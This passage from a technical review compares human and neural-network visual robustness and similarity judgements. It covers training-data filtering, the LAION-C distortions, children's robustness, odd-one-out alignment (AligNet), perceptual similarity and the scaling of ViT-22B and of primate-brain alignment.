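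The classifiers also showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the most thoroughly pruned training set in the 2023 experiment, or more than 11 million images. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the unpruned web collection and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

The researchers then trained the same CLIP transformer on several sets of 57 million images. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, some of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

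| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the network and the number of images stayed the same. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The random web set is harder to interpret because it also includes the many ambiguous images that the filter discards. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because at 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural may not be purely natural.

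Adding more photographs did not make up for the missing drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 57 million natural images and compared each with a network trained on equally many random web images. At every size, the networks trained on natural images were about 40% as accurate as the others on most rendition tests. The researchers expect this to hold for much larger training sets, but they tested only a 14-fold range. Networks trained on more natural images did need far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of natural images.

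The two experiments are compatible, although the 2024 paper says its results directly challenge the 2023 study. CLIP can recognise a sketch without having learned from a near-copy of it, as long as it has learned from other drawings. This is still generalisation, because the sketch is new, but it is a smaller step than recognising drawings after learning only from photographs, which people are often assumed to be able to do.

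Removing renditions made little difference on photographs from new sources. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on unfiltered web images on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong). Renditions in the training data therefore don't explain CLIP's robustness on new photographs. The variety of web photographs might explain it, but filtering the training images by style can't test that.

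These results may also partly explain the 2021 finding that CLIP made the most human-like errors. Sketches, line drawings and silhouettes are three of the five image sets on which more accurate networks also had higher error consistency with people, and some of CLIP's advantage there may come from training on drawings. This is a conjecture, because neither filtering study compared the models' errors with people's.

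### LAION-C

The same objection applies to distortions. Noise, blur and compression damage are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the distortions in ImageNet-C, the standard test of 15 corruptions, and easily found similar images. They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even in a web-scale collection:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
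- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image with short, bent vertical strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The researchers chose the distortions from a larger pool, partly because current networks still struggled with them. That choice should, if anything, put networks at a disadvantage. The researchers set the strongest of five levels of distortion so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess. The test has 131,040 images in 16 categories, some of which differ from those in the model-vs-human benchmark.

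To show that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used a CLIP-trained network to compare image features. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Networks also did worse on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence, because a distortion can be hard only because it destroys information. Neither result proves that similar images are absent from the web. The software for the glitch effect, for instance, was inspired by a public program for making glitched pictures, so it is safer to call the distortions rare than new.

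In the human experiment, nineteen people each judged 600 images, half with one distortion and half with another, so about six people judged each distortion. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The viewing time was much longer than the 200 milliseconds in model-vs-human and allowed eye movements, so brief viewing can't explain a network's advantage. Participants practised on other distortions and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

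The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over the five levels. The "best observers" figures use whoever scored highest on each distortion, so their mean of 55.2% isn't any one person's score.

| Observer | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best observers | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
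| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

The two leading networks, EVA-G and EVA02-L, are vision transformers. Both beat the average person by about 20 points, but the lead comes almost entirely from the luminance, shapes and stickers distortions, where EVA-G averages 77% and the best observers 47%. The best observers do better on mosaic, glitched and vertical lines, averaging 64% to EVA-G's 58%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and since replaced, beat the average person overall but did worse than the average person on mosaic and glitched images.

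The ranking doesn't follow the number of training images. EVA-G and EVA02-L were pre-trained on about 30 and 38 million images, but both scored higher than the 57.3% of a large CLIP transformer (ViT-H) pre-trained on 2 billion. A ViT-B trained on the larger ImageNet collection scored 47.1%, level with the average person, while a ViT-B pre-trained on the 2 billion web images scored 36.4%. These networks also differ in training method, image resolution and patch size, so the comparison doesn't show that extra data is useless.

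### New distortions on familiar photographs

The LAION-C results are evidence against the strongest version of the coverage objection, that networks recognise only the kinds of image they were trained on. The best networks matched or beat people on distortions that had probably been rare in their training data. ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, so not every trained network can do this.

But only the distortions are unfamiliar. The underlying photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and all the networks in the table except GPT-4o and Gemini had trained on ImageNet's training photographs. They could therefore have learned which backgrounds tend to appear with which objects in that collection. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%, so the visible background becomes a useful clue, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks use it. Such a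 network is robust in the sense that it gives the right answer, but it may identify a fish more from the surrounding water than from the fish itself.

A distortion can be rare on the web and still resemble part of a network's training. The EVA networks, for example, learned by masked image modelling, which means filling in hidden parts of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with partly covered objects.

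Model-vs-human overlaps more directly with the training data, because ImageNet-trained networks have probably processed the clean originals of its twelve graded sets. The networks did worse than people in 2018 despite this advantage, which makes that result more convincing, but the same advantage makes a narrow win over people less convincing. The overlap can't explain CLIP's lead over ImageNet networks in error consistency, because the ImageNet networks had more direct exposure to the photographs. LAION-C avoids this particular problem because networks aren't trained on validation images.

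Li and colleagues found that error consistency (kappa) between networks and people reached about 0.4 at most. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Only one person judged each image, so the experiment has no measure of how well people agree with each other and can't show how large the remaining gap is. They also appear to have pooled easy and hard images, which raises kappa whenever two observers both succeed on weak distortions and both fail on strong ones, even if they agree on little else.

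When GPT-4o got stickered images wrong, it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the picture behind them, a mistake people would be expected to avoid. Its written explanations also described features that weren't there, though such explanations don't reliably show how a system reached its answer.

### Children and the broad visual diet

The coverage objection could also apply to people. They grow up with fog, rain, dirty windows and picture books, so perhaps they too are robust only because they have met similar conditions before. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that human vision is more general than that, because someone in their first shower of confetti can still recognise the things around them. But that person has probably seen falling snow, so the example doesn't settle the question.

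If people owe their robustness to years of experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then had unlimited time to point to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. Some children judged images with salt-and-pepper noise, others eidolons (warped images) or cue-conflict images. The researchers turned the experiment into a game to keep the children interested.

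The 4- to 6-year-olds recognised fewer images than adults did, both undistorted and at every level of distortion. But noise and warping reduced their accuracy, relative to clear images, by nearly the same proportion as adults'. Much of their lower accuracy came from particular categories. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%. Robustness hardly improved after about the age of nine.

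The researchers then estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds. Between movements, the eyes pause on one spot, and young children make about 2.56 of these pauses, or fixations, per second. That gives

$$99.4 \text{ million} \times 2.56 \approx 254 \text{ million fixations}$$

Many of those fixations fall on the same toy or wall, so Huber and colleagues also made lower estimates of 85 million (about one new image per second), 10.6 million (roughly one every eight or nine seconds) and 4.2 million. They describe the last as one image per minute, but it is one in every 60 fixations, or about one every 23 seconds.

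Images can be counted in two ways for networks as well, either as different images or as presentations, which include repeats.

| Network | Different images | Presentations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 1.28 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

Children need far less data than the models when data is measured by the number of image presentations. ResNeXt-101 had processed about as many images as a five-year-old, going by the two higher estimates of the child's fixations, but it was clearly less robust. SWAG, a CNN, was about as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had 7.2 billion image presentations, compared with at most 779 million fixations for them.

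The contrast is less clear when only different images are counted. BiT-M was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, and its 14 million training images fall between the low estimates for a five-year-old (10.6 million) and an eight-year-old (16.9 million). Whether children learn from less data than this network therefore depends on what counts as a new image. Neither count measures how varied the images are. Toddlers see a few objects very often, but they see them from many angles, in motion and while touching them.

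The study also gave people a small advantage. To avoid frustrating the children, Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, but they didn't select images that networks found easy. Children in the youngest group judged only about 63 images each on average in the noise experiment. The study included nobody under four, so it can't show how much robustness children acquire in their first years.

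Within these limits, the results count against the idea that human robustness needs decades of exposure to damaged images. They are weaker evidence on whether people need exposure to drawings to recognise them, because most four-year-olds know drawings well from picture books. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings from CLIP's training set, but no one has run a comparable experiment on children.

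Children also resembled adults in ways that the networks did not. The youngest group had a shape bias of 88%, compared with 97% for adults. BiT-M reached 57% and SWSL 56%, although SWSL had trained on 67 times as many different images as BiT-M. SWAG seems to have scored lower, but its published figures, 45% shape and 65% texture, can't both be right because they add up to more than 100%. On noisy images, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people. Some of that gap may reflect differences in accuracy, but children and adults tended to find the same noisy pictures difficult.

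## 2022 to 2025: similarity judgements and the perception of image differences

All the tests described so far ask people and networks to name an object. A person and a network can both call a picture "lizard" and still differ on what a lizard resembles. People group lizards with other animals, whereas a network may place them close to ferns because photographs of both tend to be green and leafy. Neither accuracy nor error consistency would show this difference, so researchers also measure representational alignment.

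Some experiments measure how similar people find different objects, such as a lizard and a dog, while others measure how different a photograph looks from a distorted copy of itself. Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets tend to match people's judgements of objects better, although making a network larger brings little or no improvement by itself. For distorted copies, larger and more accurate networks tend to match people's judgements less well.

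### The odd-one-out task

When people pick the odd one out of three pictures, they show which two they find most alike. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used such choices for THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects with one picture each. Martin Hebart and colleagues had earlier collected 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people online.

A network can do this task without any training on it. Each picture produces a vector $x_i$ in one of the network's last layers, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

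$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a fern and a dog, and a network's similarities are 0.6 for lizard and fern, 0.4 for lizard and dog, and 0.1 for fern and dog. The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, so the dog is the network's odd one out. If a person picked the fern, the network is wrong on this triplet. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the person's.

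No network could match people on every triplet, because people disagree with each other. Most would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. If 15 of 25 people pick the fern in the example above, even the best possible answer matches only 60% of them. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and used them to estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise limit, at about 67.2%. A network that scores 60% is therefore only about 7 percentage points below the estimated maximum.

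### Data and objective matter more than size

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested nearly 80 trained networks. For each one, they also learned a linear transformation, a matrix $W$ that replaces every vector $x$ with $Wx$. This matrix can stretch, shrink and mix directions of the representation, but it can't add information about a picture that the vector lacks. Training $W$ increased the similarity of the pairs that people found most alike. The researchers used different objects for training and testing, so memorising which objects belong together could not improve the test results.

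| Network | Training images | Accuracy before transformation | Accuracy after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B | 14 million | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 400 million, with text | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G | about 3 billion | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Model size made almost no difference to odd-one-out accuracy. In one set of ResNets trained in the same way, those with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored about 56% after the transformation. These ResNets were among 16 designs with similar training, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 72% to 81% but whose odd-one-out accuracy after the transformation ranged only from 55.0% to 56.1%. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and untransformed odd-one-out accuracy was 0.10.

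The triplet format doesn't explain this weak correlation. The researchers built a similar task in which two pictures came from the same broad category, such as vehicles, and the third from another. Accuracy on this task had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers are therefore better at finding the odd one out when category labels define the answer, but not when human judgements define it.

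The training objective clearly affected how well networks agreed with people. Two ResNet-50s with nearly identical ImageNet accuracy (77.6% and 77.9%) scored 45.8% and 52.8% on the untransformed task. The first was trained with label smoothing, which replaces a label such as "certainly a cat" with "almost certainly a cat". The second used an objective that compares the vectors only by direction. Among self-supervised networks, those trained to push different photographs apart agreed with people better than those trained only to bring copies of the same photograph together, even though the latter classified ImageNet more accurately.

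More training data usually helped. ViT-B gained about six points, both before and after the transformation, when its training set grew from 1.2 million images to 14 million. The larger set also has many more classes, so the number of images may not be the reason. After the transformation, the larger ViT-L gained nothing from the same change in training data. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people, agreed with people less than comparable networks trained on ImageNet.

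Language supervision isn't necessary for high agreement. ViT-G learned from class labels and scored slightly higher than CLIP, although it is larger and was trained on more images. After the transformation, ViT-G and the networks trained with text all scored between about 60% and 61.5%, though the text-trained networks' datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that more data is unlikely to close the remaining gap of about six points.

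### What the transformation recovers

Before the transformation, CLIP agreed with people less than AlexNet did, but afterwards it was almost seven points ahead. The untransformed figures favour AlexNet a little, because the researchers reported the better of two layers for networks trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's vectors evidently contain much of the information behind people's choices but weight it differently than people do. The untransformed score measures how well the existing distances between vectors match people's choices, while the transformed score measures how much of the human pattern can be recovered from the vectors.

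The transformations also improved agreement with two independent sets of similarity judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not train the transformations on these arrangements, so they had learned something more general than how to do the odd-one-out task.

The networks recovered some of the distinctions people make better than others. They represented animals and food well, but were weaker on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Networks trained on very large datasets represented sports equipment much better than the others did. A tennis racket and a football look different, so to group them a network needs to learn what they are used for, or at least where they tend to appear together.

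### Judging damaged images

Comparing a photograph with a damaged copy tests something else, because both pictures show the same object. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, used a dataset called BAPPS. Each trial shows a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, one blurred and one noisy, for example. People choose the version that looks closer to the original. A network chooses the one with the smaller distance, calculated from its activity at several layers:

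$$d(x_0,x_1)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\lVert y^{l}_{0,h,w}-y^{l}_{1,h,w}\rVert^2$$

Here $y^l_{0,h,w}$ and $y^l_{1,h,w}$ are the two patches' vectors at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, scaled to a standard length, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. A network's score on a trial is the share of people who made the same choice. If four of five people prefer the blurred version, a network scores 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the noisy one. The perceptual score is the average over all trials, times 100. People score only 73.9, because they often disagree, and an untrained network scores 64.3, so a difference of one or two points is roughly 10 to 20% of the gap between them.

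Kumar and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. Among standard networks, the better classifiers had lower perceptual scores. An 18-layer ResNet classified 52.0% of the photographs correctly and had a perceptual score of 68.5. The largest EfficientNet, another CNN, classified 66.3% correctly but had a perceptual score of 67.2. AlexNet had reached 68.9 in earlier work.

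Making a ResNet smaller improved its perceptual score only up to a point. A six-layer version scored 69.1, but even shallower ones lost both accuracy and perceptual score. So as classification accuracy increases, networks first get better at judging image differences, then get worse.

The same pattern appeared over the course of training. ResNet-50 reached its best perceptual score, 69.7, within the first few passes over ImageNet, and fell to 68.2 by the end. ResNet-200 peaked at 69.5 and ended at 67.6. With a different way of comparing patches, a six-layer ResNet stopped early in training scored 70.2, as high as the best earlier network trained directly on people's BAPPS judgements. The final networks still did better than an untrained one, so they lost only part of their early gains.

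Kumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the decline, but the cause is still unknown. Comparing whole patches instead of matching positions raised the scores, but the inverted U remained. Choosing the best single layer did not remove the disadvantage of deep networks. Training on fewer classes narrowed but did not close the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200. Networks with low scores did not rely more on fine detail.

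In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) studied transformers from a public collection of more than 50,000 trained networks, which vary in size, training data and training method. They tested the networks on TID2013, a set of 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. People had rated the quality of each distorted image, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the distance between a network's outputs for the original and the distorted version.

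Larger transformers matched the ratings less well, whatever their training set. Training on 13 million different images instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total number of image presentations stayed the same. Showing a network the same images more often made the match worse, especially for transformers with 24 layers. Altering the training images more strongly also made it worse.

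Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the effect of repeated exposure to overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to other images. Their own comparison of training sets makes this doubtful. With the total number of presentations fixed, each image in the smaller set appeared ten times as often as each image in the larger one, yet the match hardly changed. Techniques that normally reduce overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, also lowered the match. Longer training is a more likely explanation than repetition, and it fits the decline that Kumar and colleagues observed during training.

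### Recognising an object and noticing damage

These results don't contradict the finding that some large networks make human-like errors when naming objects. An observer has to disregard the noise in a photograph to name the cat in it, but has to notice the noise to rate how damaged the photograph is. People can do both, but a classifier needs only the first ability, and nothing in its training requires it to represent damage in a way that resembles human perception.

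Suppose a network produces nearly the same vector for a clean photograph of a cat, a slightly compressed copy and a very noisy copy. It can label all three "cat", and it can start to fail at the same noise levels as people. But the tiny distances between its vectors may not reflect how much worse the noisy copy looks than the compressed one.

That example may be too simple, because networks with low perceptual scores were not generally less sensitive to damage. For trials on which everyone agreed, Kumar and colleagues measured how far ResNet-200 placed each patch from the original, then subtracted the preferred patch's distance from the rejected patch's. On average, this difference stayed about the same during training while the perceptual score fell. Training may therefore change which kinds of damage produce large distances, even if the network still responds to damage overall.

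The experiments also use different parts of a network. The network's name for an object comes from its final output, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the last layers agreed best with people on object similarity. They cite earlier work in which the intermediate layers of small networks best matched people's judgements of distorted images. One network can therefore resemble people in how it groups objects but differ from them in how it responds to compression or noise.

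### Training networks on human similarity judgements

Since adding data seemed unlikely to close the gap in object similarity, researchers tried to train networks on the human judgements themselves. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes the most extensive attempt, AligNet. The study starts from the premise that networks represent close relationships, such as those between dog breeds, much better than broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. For example, a standard ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits.

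THINGS has only 1,854 pictures, too few to retrain a large network. The researchers therefore used its human choices, by then 4.7 million from 12,340 people, to adjust a teacher network, SigLIP, a CLIP-type model. A linear transformation plus a constant shift raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They fitted the transformation to estimates of how likely people were to make each choice, so the teacher also learned which triplets people find ambiguous.

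The researchers then grouped ImageNet's photographs by their similarity in the adjusted teacher. They generated 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one group and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher's three similarities became three probabilities, and training adjusted a second network, the student, to produce similar ones. If $p$ is the teacher's probability that a pair is the most similar and $q$ is the student's, the error for a triplet is

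$$L=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\log\frac{p}{q}$$

In the lizard example, converting the network's similarities to probabilities gives 0.41 for lizard and fern, 0.34 for lizard and dog, and 0.25 for fern and dog, if we ignore a scaling constant. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the same pairs are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The error is then 0.27, and training reduces it by moving the lizard towards the dog and away from the fern. A penalty on large changes to the student's parameters helps preserve what it had already learned.

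To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, five for each triplet. A triplet showed pictures from three different categories, three pictures from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. The table shows agreement on triplets from three different categories, which require broad comparisons. The unaligned teacher is the same SigLIP network without the adjustment to human choices, so the last two columns differ only in whether human judgements influenced the teacher.

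| Student | Original | Linear transformation only | Unaligned teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on ImageNet | 40.1% | 46.3% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised on a larger dataset | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, trained with text | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

Across all seven students, the teacher adjusted with human judgements produced agreement 8 to 19 points higher than the unaligned teacher did. But ViT-L had already gained 22 points from the unaligned teacher, which had learned from a far larger collection of images and texts. Comparing ViT-L only before and after AligNet would therefore overstate the effect of the human judgements.

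For SigLIP, a linear transformation alone worked almost as well as the whole procedure, but it helped the ImageNet networks much less. This fits the results from 2022. Networks trained on large, varied datasets already contain most of the information needed for broad comparisons, while those trained on ImageNet have to learn more of it. Among the ImageNet networks, the smaller ViT-S agreed with people more than ViT-L did before AligNet, but slightly less than ViT-L afterwards.

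All the students scored above the human figure of 61.9% on broad comparisons, but they didn't necessarily judge similarity better than people. The human figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, and a majority answer is easier to predict than an individual's. Without AligNet, two Google models that have since been replaced, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.0% and 61.3%, the second already close to the human figure.

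The improvement was smaller for pictures from the same category, where the human-adjusted teacher produced between 0.1 and 7 points more agreement than the unaligned one. The students also reflected human uncertainty better. On broad comparisons, a student's three probabilities now tended to be closer together for triplets that people took longer to judge.

### Does human-like similarity make networks more robust?

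AligNet also improved accuracy on images unlike those used for training. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors of the original and aligned networks. One test, BREEDS, uses some types within a category for training and others for testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognise poodles. All the aligned networks did better on this test. They also did better on ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that mislead an ordinary ResNet-50, by up to 9.5 percentage points. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across networks and datasets.

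Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers worked, announced that correcting the differences from human judgements makes networks more robust. The experiment is better evidence for this than a correlation, because the researchers changed the networks and then measured the result. But the main OOD comparisons are between the original networks and the fully aligned ones, so they combine the effect of human judgements with everything else the students learned from SigLIP, a teacher with far more varied training. Isolating the human contribution would require comparing OOD accuracy between students of the adjusted and unaligned teachers, as the table does for agreement.

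BREEDS also tests something close to what AligNet trains directly, since moving different animals closer together should help a classifier recognise an unfamiliar kind of animal. The improvement on ImageNet-A is harder to explain this way, but its images are still ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to new photographs is only weakly related to robustness to artificial damage, so the results may not hold for the noisy, blurred and drawn images in the model-vs-human benchmark.

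The results support a causal effect of this training procedure on some kinds of robustness and make it plausible that human-like similarity contributes to it. They don't show that a robust network needs human-like similarity. CLIP is far more robust than AlexNet, but before any transformation, a large CLIP network agreed with people's odd-one-out choices less often.

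## 2023 to 2026: size and data varied separately

ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, is the usual example for the claim that bigger networks see more like people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for the model, the highest then recorded for a network and not far below the human 96%.

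But ViT-22B differs from earlier networks in more than size. It has about 360 times as many parameters as AlexNet and was trained on more than 3,000 times as many labelled images, about 4 billion. The 87% could come from the number of parameters, the number of images, the wider range of things they show, or the last stage of training.

### Three versions of ViT-22B

After the main training, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-22B on ImageNet at resolutions of 224, 384 and 560 pixels a side. The network cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224-pixel image has 256 patches and a 560-pixel image has 1,600. On the model-vs-human benchmark, the 224-pixel version had the highest OOD accuracy. The 384-pixel version had the 87% shape bias and the accuracies closest to people's, and the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency.

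These versions share their design and main training, so the differences between them must come from resolution and fine-tuning. ViT-22B has the best score on every measure only if the results of three networks are combined, and even then it only equals CLIP in error consistency.

Fine-tuning can change these scores considerably without adding parameters. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), fine-tuning on altered images raised the shape bias of both a ResNet and a vision transformer. It also made the ResNet's errors less human-like but hardly changed the transformer's. Gavrikov and colleagues found that fine-tuning a CLIP network on ordinary ImageNet photographs greatly reduced its shape bias. ViT-22B was also trained last on ImageNet, yet its shape bias still reached 87%, so the effect of fine-tuning varies between networks.

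One cleaner comparison is between ViT-22B and ViT-e, a network with 3.9 billion parameters that learned from the same data. Djolonga and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's unchanged features and tested it on several sets of images.

| Test images | ViT-e | ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in varied scenes) | 71.5% | 74.3% |
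| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead a ResNet-50) | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 94.3% | 94.3% |

ViT-22B, which is five and a half times larger than ViT-e, did better on difficult photographs but no better on renditions, where ViT-e already did very well. This is reasonable evidence that size alone can improve OOD accuracy a little. It doesn't show whether size affects shape bias or error consistency, because on those measures the study compared ViT-22B mainly with networks from the 2021 benchmark, which had learned from other data. ViT-22B also matched people less well than every earlier network in the comparison when judging how different two damaged copies of a photograph look.

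### Six hundred networks trained for the purpose

To separate size from data, researchers have to train the networks themselves. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600. (The ventral stream is the brain's object-recognition pathway. It runs from an area called V1 at the back of the head through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT.)

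Their networks include AlexNet, five ResNets, three EfficientNets, four vision transformers, four ConvNeXts (a more recent type of CNN) and the recurrent network CORnet-S. They also built 33 variants of the 18-layer ResNet by changing its depth or scaling its width from one-sixteenth to four times the original. The largest standard design, ViT-L, has about 300 million parameters, roughly a seventieth as many as ViT-22B.

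The training images came mostly from ImageNet and from Ecoset, which has about 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The researchers trained networks on the full collections and on samples of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. For ImageNet, the totals range from 1,000 to about 1.3 million images. Within each collection, the samples share the same categories and source, so this experiment comes much closer to varying only the number of images than comparing ImageNet with a web collection does.

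Five tests from Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks, measured how well the networks matched primates. Four use neural recordings from monkeys. The V1 and V2 tests use the responses of 205 neurons to 315 pictures of textures, and the V4 and IT tests use signals recorded from 256 electrodes while monkeys viewed 2,560 images. The researchers fitted each network to the responses to 90% of the images and tested its predictions on the other 10%. The fifth test compares behaviour. All scores are fractions of the highest score possible given the noise in the data.

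### The fitted curves

For each kind of test, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a power law, a curve often used to describe how language models improve with scale:

$$S = 1-\left(E + A\,X^{-\alpha}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the alignment score and $X$ is the quantity being scaled, which can be the number of parameters, the number of images shown in training, or the compute. $E$ is the misalignment that would remain at unlimited scale. $A$ sets how much misalignment scale can remove, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly. The score approaches a perfect 1 if $E$ is zero and levels off below 1 otherwise.

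With compute $\tilde{C}$ counted in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, the results were

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1-1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48-0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16}$$

The fitted $E$ is zero for behaviour, while neural alignment levels off at 0.48. For a network trained with $10^{19}$ operations, $\tilde{C}$ is a million. A million to the power −0.06 is 0.44, so the predicted behavioural score is 1 − 1.4 × 0.44, or about 0.39. For neural alignment, a million to the power −0.16 is 0.11, so the prediction is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.11, or 0.42. The same calculation for other amounts of compute gives the following.

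| Training compute (operations) | Predicted behavioural alignment | Predicted neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

From the first row to the last, compute grows a millionfold and behavioural alignment more than triples, but neural alignment barely changes after the second row.

The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score slowly, with each hundredfold increase in compute removing only about a quarter of the remaining misalignment. Under the formula, reaching 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations. Training ViT-22B took about $4\times10^{23}$, by a common rule of thumb (six operations for each parameter and patch), so reaching 0.9 would take several hundred million times as much compute. This estimate is very rough because the published exponent, 0.06, is rounded. The unrounded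 value could be anywhere between 0.055 and 0.065, and the required compute changes by a factor of more than 1,000 over that range.

### Why more data beat more parameters

Enlarging the network while using the full training set gave an estimated alignment ceiling of 0.44. Adding images gave ceilings of 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for Ecoset. The differences are small, but larger networks also plateaued sooner and needed many more images than small networks of the same design to reach the same score.

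To find the best way to spend a fixed budget, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted one formula to the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images shown $D$ together:

$$1-S = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

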